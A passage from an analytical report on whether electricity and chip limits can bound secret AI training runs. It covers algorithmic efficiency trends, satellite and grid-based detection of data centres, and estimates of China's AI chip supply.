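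The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each word. Compared with an LSTM, these models become 63% more efficient each year, only because they are growing. Compared with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, they are always about twice as efficient, so their yearly gain is zero. A hidden project starts from today's methods, so a rate measured from a 2012 baseline could greatly overstate the project's gain next year.

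There is evidence that scale does not explain everything. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Patel and Han suggest that better data might even favour small models, because they have little room for junk and so benefit more from careful filtering, while large models can absorb almost anything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not settle the matter because it had too few models spread over a wide enough range of training compute.

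For a hidden project that relies on public methods, it looks reasonable to assume, as a best guess, that the power needed for a given capability falls 2-fold to 3-fold a year. An upper bound has to assume at least 10-fold a year, since nobody can currently rule that out.

### The price of using a model is a different number

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures cost rather than power. It reports that the cost of getting a model to achieve a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold each year since 2023, based on five benchmarks. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

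This cost can fall even if training needs just as much power. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers both lower it. Developers can also use extra training compute to get a smaller model that costs less to run. Patel and Han say that, partly for this reason, frontier developers train on up to 100 times more data than would be best for training alone. A calculation about hidden training that used 13 as the rate would therefore include hardware gains and might partly reflect higher training compute.

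*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that efficiency improves about 3-fold a year, after removing the effect of hardware prices and, by looking only at open models, most of the effect of competition. That is a halving time of 7½ months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with the trend from Ho and colleagues, which has a halving time of 8 months, and with a guess of 4-fold a year, or 6 months, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The similar results are weak confirmation, because *The Price of Progress* measures the efficiency of using models, while Ho and colleagues measured the efficiency of training them.

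### How long a bound lasts

Let P be the power that a capability needs today, F the detection floor and g the combined yearly gain from chips and methods. After t years the capability needs P ÷ g^t. It drops below the floor when that equals F, which gives:

*years = ln(P ÷ F) ÷ ln(g)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a capability that needs 100 MW today and a floor of 10 MW, the results are:

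| Algorithmic gain per year | Combined with 1.4-fold from chips | Years until 10 MW is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| 1.6-fold | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 2-fold | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 14 | 0.9 |
| 60-fold | 84 | 0.5 |

A 2-fold gain is close to Gundlach and colleagues' result. It applies if progress continues as it did from 2012 to 2023 and the project is big enough to benefit. A 3-fold gain applies if the trend in Ho and colleagues' regression still holds, without counting any further gain from post-training. The 10-fold rate is Ho's best guess for all stages of training, and it applies if a secret project keeps up with the best developers at every stage.

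The largest known run drew over 100 MW in August 2026. If that run needed 100 MW, a single 10 MW site could reproduce its result by late 2028 at 2-fold, by early 2028 at 3-fold and by mid-2027 at 10-fold.

Better detection only modestly delays the point at which a run can go unnoticed. At the 3-fold rate, halving the detection floor to 5 MW adds about six months. Lowering it to 1 MW adds 1.6 years, as does starting with a capability that needs 1,000 MW. Stretching the run from 100 days to a year shortens the time available by about 11 months. Dividing the run among five sites of 10 MW each leaves only six months, even without lengthening it. A project that cannot replace its chips gets no hardware gain, which extends the time for a single site from 1.6 years to 2.1.

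The formula treats progress as smooth, but Gundlach and colleagues find that most of it came from rare changes of design. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2 (range 3.3 to 45.7). Another advance of that size would use up most of a tenfold margin at once, much as the switch to centrifuges upset estimates of Soviet enriched uranium.

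### Whether progress is speeding up

All these rates describe the past, and AI systems now do part of the research. The evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much difference this makes. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

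Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

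Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment.

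METR measured benchmark scores, so its result has to be converted into a rate of algorithmic progress before it can go into the formula. Suppose the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute times algorithmic efficiency, and that these used to grow 5-fold and 3-fold a year, or 15-fold together. If compute still grows 5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency must improve about 9-fold a year for scores to rise 1.4 times as fast as before, and about 34-fold for them to rise 1.9 times as fast. The power needed would then fall from 100 MW to 10 MW in 11 months or 7 months, respectively. These figures are very sensitive to the assumptions, but even the 9-fold rate is near Ho's 10-fold guess, which makes the slower rates in the table look less safe for 2027 than they were for 2023.

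A hidden project would not automatically benefit from the acceleration. It could run its own AI researchers, but they would draw on the same power budget as training.

### Shortcuts that skip most of the training

The calculation so far assumes that the project trains its model from scratch, but it may not need to. Some developers publish their models' weights, the trained values of the parameters, and anyone with enough storage can download them. Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open models were about three months behind the best publicly available models in December 2026.

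A secret project that starts from a finished model nearly as capable as a recent frontier model needs no training power to reach that level. A power bound can then limit only the training that the project adds. With H100s at 10% utilisation, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, a 10 MW site could add 6 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is 60 to 90 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for further training of a finished model.

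Additional training on this scale can make a model much more capable. Epoch AI cites estimates that a single post-training improvement usually raises capability as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. An agreement that stopped the release of new weights could not recall the copies people already have.

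Another shortcut is distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. An early example is DistilBERT, a compact copy of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If that saving carried over to large models, a project could copy the result of a 10^26 FLOP run with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which takes about 1 MW of H100s for 100 days. It may well not carry over, since BERT was tiny by current standards and modern models handle a much broader range of tasks.

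Distillation requires somebody to train a stronger model first. As Ho explains, it lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but does not by itself take the developer beyond the best model it can learn from. The project also needs a great many outputs from the stronger model. If it collects them from a company's public service, the company may notice, as Anthropic did with MiniMax. Generating them with downloaded weights avoids that risk, but the project then has to supply the electricity itself.

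Distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger one, also distorts the efficiency estimates. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model, so the saving from distillation looks like an improvement in training methods. A hidden project with access to a stronger model would benefit from this saving, but one that had to train the stronger model in secret would need enough power to train both.

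### Why a hidden project may gain less

Leading developers keep many of their methods secret. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could accelerate other developers. A secret project that knows only what is public would improve more slowly than the rates in the observational studies. Patel and Han's result may better fit such a project because they used only public recipes and text, but their runs were so small that 1.57-fold is probably too low.

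This protection may be weak. Open models are only about three months behind, which suggests that other developers soon rediscover secret methods, obtain them or do without them. A state with good spies could get them sooner. We therefore can't rely on secrecy when setting an upper bound, though we may when making a best guess.

An agreement could also try to slow the research itself. If methods stopped improving on the day it took effect, the power needed for the 100 MW capability would take 6.8 years to fall to 10 MW. If chips stopped improving too, it would never fall that far. Limits on computing might themselves slow research. Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods which pay off only at scale are hard to recognise in small experiments, so a cap on large runs would make them harder to discover. Ho gives supporting testimony from Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, that many ideas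 look good in small runs but fail in large ones.

Research on data would be much harder to restrict. The largest runs in Patel and Han's study used 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about seven hours at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. They report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error. A few dozen chips would be enough for much of that work, and no power estimate could detect them. Koopmanschap and Barten list research bans as a possible way to slow the fall in required compute, but leave estimating how much bans would help to future work.

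### Absolute and relative capability

The formula describes how soon a hidden project can reach a fixed capability. In a race, the project's position relative to everyone else matters instead, and a project with a fixed power budget falls further behind every year. Suppose the largest open runs use 10^26 FLOP now and grow 5-fold a year, while a hidden 10 MW site improves only through better chips. The open runs' advantage in training compute over the site would grow from 3–4 times today to 36–51 times in two years. If both sides' methods improve equally, the hidden model falls further behind even as it becomes more capable than any model available today.

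The right comparison depends on the danger. A government worried about losing a military or economic lead can be somewhat reassured by the widening gap. The gap matters less if the worry is a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, because that capability is still dangerous after other models have moved ahead. Defenders with better models may, however, find ways to counter it.

This reassurance also fails if an agreement stops the open frontier from advancing. If lawful runs are capped at 10^24 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, a hidden 10 MW site with H100s could already perform 25 to 35 times that limit in 100 days. If the site could get the better chips available two years later, it could perform 49 to 69 times the limit in the same period.

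## What satellites, permits and grid records can find

The calculations so far assume a known power budget, which outsiders would first have to find. They can photograph a site from above, read the permits its builders filed, or look for unexplained consumption in grid records. Epoch AI's catalogue of AI data centres is the largest public effort to use photographs and permits, though it mostly covers sites that nobody is trying to hide.

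### Reading power from a photograph

Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, news report or social media post that names a town or county, and its researchers then search images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of newly cleared land there and matched the buildings on it to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

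An AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation nearby. Researchers can use the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers can draw, since nearly all of that power turns into heat. They count the units and fans, measure the fans, and estimate cooling capacity with a statistical model fitted to hundreds of commercial cooling products. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW, while the amount of water the towers handle, as stated in a permit for the building, implies about 212 MW.

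Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in two cases and reports that its model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it had only another reference figure, such as power calculated from a known number of chips, the estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of that figure. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same reference data. The largest errors were bigger before the adjustment. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that an estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment.

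The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The cooling model can't estimate the power use of Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside, and one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

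Permits help catch such errors. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often buy enough backup to power the whole site at its peak, although this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites. Permits describe plans, which builders may change. Some local governments don't put the documents online, and practice varies even more between countries.

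A finished building may be empty, so analysts look for signs that it is running. At Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI looked for coloured streaks on the cooling-tower fans, which appear when the blades move while the satellite takes the picture. In March 2026 there was water vapour above the towers of one building but none above another, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building had streaks on its fans and cars parked in front, so Epoch AI marked it as operational. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an infrared image in which warm chillers and transformers show which parts of the mining center are in use.

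Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to extract from images. The Federation of American Scientists cites their argument in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. It accepts that no satellite can see the chips, but thinks images are good enough for broad estimates of capacity. At sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, it found that company announcements did not match the activity visible from above, so analysts can't rely on announcements alone. Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power capacity. They are still right about the chips, and an estimate of computing capacity can change by a factor of 2.5 depending on the chip type.

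### How much of the world's AI hardware is on the map

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that Epoch AI had located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI gave the same percentage in November 2025, when it launched the catalogue with 13 American sites holding about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents.

The catalogue has grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44% of global AI computing capacity in September 2026, across 86 sites. On 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage tripled in 13 months mainly because Epoch AI catalogued more sites, so low coverage is weak evidence that the remaining capacity is hard to detect.

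Even so, the catalogue alone could not rule out a secret project of several gigawatts, because too much AI hardware is uncatalogued. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covered in late November have 15.7 GW of computer power. If that is 46% of the total, the uncatalogued hardware has about 18 GW, with a confidence interval of 4 to 37 GW. Nearly all of it probably belongs to ordinary companies. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and it says that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

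Coverage is especially thin in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. The catalogue would therefore give little help to American analysts checking China's compliance with an agreement.

### Searching without a tip

No one would announce a secret project, so an analyst would have to search images of whole regions. Commercial satellite pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Covering all of China once at the lowest price would cost about $140 million, which an intelligence service could afford but most research groups could not. The search would also need pictures sharp enough to show cooling equipment, and these may cost more.

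Software would have to do most of the searching. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The 10 MW detection floor is based on this test, which included only four smaller sites, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

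Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, because a classifier that caught half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The number of large sites matters just as much, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't give it. A classifier that catches 90% of large sites would have a 35% chance of catching all of them if there were ten, but only a 4% chance if there were thirty.

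The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the point where this classifier starts to fail could be anywhere in that range or a little above it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies, or anyone who puts in more effort, may be able to find smaller facilities.

A national search would also depend on the false alarm rate, which their account doesn't include. If software examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 innocent buildings to check. Nobody had tried to disguise the buildings in the test, so its results can support a rough working floor for undisguised sites, but not a claim that a country has no hidden site above 10 MW.

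### From 100 megawatts to 100 kilowatts

Koopmanschap and Barten analyse the problem by size, assuming about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The table follows their analysis, except that the signs and similar loads in the first row draw on Epoch AI's catalogue. The last column uses the earlier result that a megawatt of H100s performs roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit precision.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | Ordinary loads like it | Training in 100 days (FLOP) |
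|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large buildings, substation, extensive cooling | Declared AI sites, heavy industry | 3 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus factories and large campuses | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | 3 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 100 kW | None | Millions of businesses in the US alone | 3 × 10^23 |

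A 100 MW site is easy to see but may not look suspicious, because the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue average about 160 MW of computer power. To keep such a site secret, a state would have to hide the building or give a convincing false account of it. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment is difficult at this size, but they don't rule it out.

At 10 MW, the best clue is a mismatch between the building and its cooling. The computers fit in about 2,000 square metres but may need an array of cooling towers, which is economic only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider an array at a 2,000-square-metre building anomalous. But the country has millions of commercial buildings, and 3% of the smaller ones is still at least tens of thousands. The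 clue therefore works only if the image is good enough to distinguish a tall array on the ground from the modest towers on ordinary roofs.

Electricity records are of limited help at this size. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, which distinguishes it from an office but not from chemical plants, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, which also run around the clock. The estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW (70% confidence interval) is probably too low, because it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for their own use.

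Even the cooling equipment of a 1 MW data centre looks ordinary. Manufacturers' standard designs for this size use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also sit beside hospitals and supermarkets. Buildings with central chillers make up 3% of American commercial buildings but 19% of the floor space. The number of data centres above 1 MW is unknown, but it must fall between the number above 10 MW and the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

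A 100 kW cluster fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. Neither satellite images nor electricity meter readings could single it out. Aerial photographs would do no better, because they show the same exterior in more detail, and the aircraft need permission to enter the airspace.

More efficient chips change every row of this table, because the signs depend on how much power a cluster draws. A cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s needs much less power if it is built with Nvidia's Rubin chips. At Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kW per Rubin, it draws about 6 MW if the comparison uses 16-bit arithmetic and about 3 MW if it uses 8-bit. That is inside or just below the range in which Clymer's test had no sites. A cluster that satellites can usually find today may therefore become hard to find within one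 or two generations of chips, even if image analysis stays as good as it is now.

Deliberate concealment weakens the evidence at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents when the owner tries to hide them. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain, and they have no test of a disguised site. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could help with underground sites. They have to be near the target, so they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country.

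Combining methods helps because a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of power, and a site with its own power supply may still have visible cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten call the two kinds of evidence independent, which seems right when the owner isn't hiding anything. But an owner who is hiding a site would presumably disguise both its appearance and its power use, so if one method misses the site, the other is more likely to miss it too.

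### Subtracting known uses on a national grid

The subtraction method subtracts every known use from a country's total electricity consumption to see whether any is unaccounted for. It doesn't require images of the site or depend on how many buildings the project occupies. But national totals are too large for a hidden project to be noticeable in what remains.

A hidden load of 1 GW running all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours). China uses about 10,000 TWh a year and the United States about 4,000, so the load would be about 0.09% of Chinese consumption or 0.2% of American consumption. A 1% error in the national totals would equal 11 GW running continuously in China and 4.6 GW in the United States.

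Estimates of the known uses also contain errors, and subtracting them from the total adds their errors to the error in the total. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that data centres use 4–5% of American electricity. The gap between 4% and 5% is 40 TWh a year, enough to run four and a half hidden 1 GW projects. Uncertainty remains even with detailed data on individual sites. Epoch AI's 99 sites, most of them American, can draw 20.4 GW including cooling, but they probably use 60–80% of that on average, a range of 4 GW. American power lines lose about 5% of the country's generation, or around 23 GW, so misjudging that loss by a twentieth could hide another gigawatt.

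Comparing one year's consumption with the next would remove errors that stay the same, but demand changes too much for a single project to stand out. Chinese consumption has recently grown by around 5% a year, which adds about 57 GW of average load. A new 1 GW project would be less than 2% of that growth.

Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent for using energy statistics in this way. Economists compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. But a discrepancy in the growth of an entire economy could easily amount to a percentage point or more, and a secret data centre would leave one at least ten times smaller.

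Subtracting known uses from China's total electricity consumption gives a valid but nearly useless upper bound on hidden AI training. If an analyst found nothing left over, with a margin of error of 1% of the total, hidden training could still be using 11 GW. Even with H100s, that is enough power for 3 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, more than 300 times the compute of a recent frontier run.

The method works better in a small area. With the same 1% error, a 1 GW load stands out only if the area's average consumption is below 100 GW, and a 10 MW load only if it is below 1 GW, about what San Diego uses. An analyst would need trustworthy figures for single provinces or cities and a good knowledge of their industries, as in the 1958 American study of the Soviet Urals power grid. Governments often publish less at this level, so the figures may have to come from spies.

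### Power that the records miss or mix up

Some data centres generate their own electricity. Their consumption may not appear in the utility's records, and the capacity of the grid connection no longer limits what the site can draw. The analyst then has to look for the generators and their fuel, or go back to the cooling equipment, which removes the same heat wherever the power comes from. Koopmanschap and Barten write that American policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power could make on-site generation look normal. A state may also have large supplies outside the civilian grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

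When a secret project runs inside a declared data centre, the analyst may know the site's power use accurately and still know little about the project, because the measurement covers everything in the building. Using 8-bit numbers, 1% of the capacity at Colossus 2 could perform about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. No estimate from cooling equipment is accurate to 1%, and even a perfect meter would not show which customer's work used the power. Lawfare reports that data centre landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. The upper bound on the secret project therefore remains the site's entire supply.

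Splitting a run over several sites leaves the total power about the same or slightly higher, but each site may fall below the detection floor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres. According to the report, a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford this arrangement even if it cost 30% more than a single site.

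Google has already trained a large model, Gemini Ultra, across several data centres, though it has not said how many. Public estimates are that the run used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 TPUv4 chips, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips. Each chip has roughly a quarter of an H100's 16-bit speed, so at 40% utilisation they would together perform 5 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The data centres exchanged corrections constantly over Google's own high-speed network, which is much better than a scattered secret project would probably have.

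Methods that need less communication had much less evidence behind them in early 2025. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes one from Google DeepMind in which groups of chips exchange compressed corrections while they continue to train. The researchers tested it on models with up to 4 billion parameters, and it performed about as well as ordinary training. If they used the usual 20 words or word parts of training text per parameter, the largest of these runs took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/500 of the strictest limit in the proposed treaties. The method's advantage seemed to grow with the size of the model, but Gemini Ultra took more than 20,000 times as much computation as the largest test, so a developer would take a serious risk by relying on these results for a frontier run.

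Splitting a run across several sites also gives searchers more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites independently had a 10% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 88%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 18%. More sites also need more staff, any of whom might talk. Finding one site wouldn't reveal how many others there were, so these extra chances help an inspector prove a violation more than they help an analyst estimate the size of the project.

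### Whether to watch the energy or the chips

These difficulties have led researchers to disagree about where to put their effort. Wasil and colleagues include energy monitoring among the methods that a government can use without the suspected state's consent. The government can obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices, then estimate the FLOP from the energy used. Because energy monitoring can miss a disguised load or one spread over many small sites, Wasil and colleagues recommend combining it with other methods, so that customs records, satellite images or insiders can reveal what it misses.

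*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, favours tracking chips from the factory, mainly because Scher and Thiergart don't expect anyone to detect small data centres reliably. They think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and they count around 500 existing data centres with more than 10 MW that could house one.

They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement is meant to control. Inspectors who visited every medium-sized data centre would be looking for AI chips anyway, and most of their visits would be wasted, since more than 80% of data centre electricity went to other computing when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Some of the data centres would run classified government networks, which no state would willingly open to inspectors. Chip factories are much easier to monitor, because fewer than 20 make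 the world's AI chips.

Their case is strong for chips that have not yet been made, provided that the countries with the factories cooperate. It is weaker for chips sold before an agreement began, some of which have no known owner. Inspectors would have to find those chips, and electricity use could help because a cluster has to draw power wherever it is. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a tracking system captured every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. A government with no agreement can't send inspectors to a foreign factory, so it has to rely much more on satellites, grid data and spies.

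Scher and Thiergart want both kinds of monitoring, though they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, also combines them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that inspectors would find most existing chips in giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project expects these methods to account for 98.5% of existing chips.

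The remainder could still be a large project. A comment on the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. With the chips used in Colossus 2, the computers alone would draw about 1.3 GW, and keeping each site below a 10 MW detection floor would take at least 130 sites. With Rubin chips, the same computing capacity, measured at 8-bit precision, would draw about 0.4 GW and need a little over 40 sites.

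## Counting chips as a second bound

A hidden project needs chips as well as electricity. An analyst who can count the chips therefore gets another upper bound, and the smaller of the two applies:

*chips running = the smaller of (chips held) and (power budget ÷ power per chip)*

The table applies this to two hypothetical projects that use H100s, with the earlier figures of 1.0 to 1.4 kW per chip and 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP per chip in 100 days.

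| | Ample power, few chips | Ample chips, little power |
|---|---|---|
| Power budget | 100 MW | 10 MW |
| Chips held | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips the power could run | 71,000–100,000 | 7,100–10,000 |
| Chips running | 20,000 | 7,100–10,000 |
| Training compute in 100 days | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5–3.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

Tripling the power supply of the project with few chips would not let it train anything larger. An estimate based only on its electricity would overstate its training compute by a factor of 3.5 to 5. The other project has five times as many chips but does at most half as much training, so an estimate based only on its chip count would be too high by a factor of 10 to 14.

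A count in H100-equivalents also avoids some of the errors in a power estimate, because the analyst no longer needs the site's power, its overhead factor or the power per chip. With the ranges in the earlier error budget, an exact count would narrow the combined uncertainty from about ninefold to about sevenfold, but counts of chips that somebody wants to hide are far from exact.

### The world's chips and their owners

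Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips in the world mainly from chipmakers' revenue, which it converts into a number of chips using average prices. It then divides the chips among buyers, using Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue and analysts' estimates of each customer's share. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

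Koopmanschap and Barten bound the largest hidden cluster at about a million chips. They start from the 4.5 million chips, out of 20.2 million worldwide, that Epoch AI had not traced to a named company. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents. Of the 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and puts 3.36 million in an "other" category, which mixes smaller known companies with unknown owners. The million is a rough judgement of how many chips would remain untraced after more work. Elsewhere, Koopmanschap and Barten put the number with no known owner at "hundreds of thousands to millions".

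A million H100s would draw 1 to 1.4 GW. The world total gives a similar figure. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 GW. If that figure covers only the chips' rated draw, like those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, their data centres draw about twice as much, or at least 1.3 GW per million. Huawei's chips would need about 2.1 GW per million before cooling.

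These gigawatts are an upper bound because they are what a single cluster would draw if it contained every chip without a known owner. The real chips are probably spread among many small owners, and some will be broken or in storage. Epoch AI counts a chip when the maker records the sale, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches it on. A gap in the records is also weak evidence of a secret stockpile, as it proved to be with Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons materials.

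The "other" category also absorbs errors made elsewhere in the count. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected its failure to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from that category, which had inflated it by around a million H100-equivalents, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think may be missing. Nvidia chips make up most of the world total, so misjudging the largest customers' share of Nvidia's sales by five percentage points would change the category by at least half a million H100-equivalents.

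Ownership doesn't show who uses a chip, either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies, and Epoch AI lists those chips under the companies that own them. A secret project that rented chips through a front company would also be training on chips with a known owner.

### How many chips China can use

China resembles the project with ample power and few chips. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* puts data centres at 1.68% of Chinese electricity consumption, or about 19 GW on average. That much power could run 14 to 19 million H100s. ChinaTalk's 2026 count of chip supply is only about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, plus another million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

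| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal imports, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. These imports include about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are so slow at arithmetic that together they count as only 224,000 H100s. Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100-equivalents. These figures use the chips' rated speeds, which ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always reach.

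The rented chips are the least certain part of the count. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say. ChinaTalk also thinks long-distance delays make the rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. A reader objected that distance from China is no barrier to training and that Chinese limits on exporting user data probably matter more. The objection looks right, since the chips in a training run need fast connections to each other, not to the developer's office.

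The total ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million, which cancels most of the accuracy gained by counting chips. Combining this uncertainty with the errors in precision, utilisation and time gives a range of more than eightfold, close to the ninefold range for a power estimate. The chip bound is still more informative for China because it is much lower than the power bound.

Chinese companies' experience also suggests that they lack chips more than power. *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好* (Yang, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, missing its target, mainly because the company could not buy enough GPUs. According to Caixin Global's *Computing shortage forces Chinese AI firms to ration services* (2026), Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their previous level, and Moonshot AI repeatedly restricted access to its Kimi model.

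### Working backwards from demand

ChinaTalk also estimated China's computing from the work its chips do. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses of finished models need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. If these chips are busy 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 of them.

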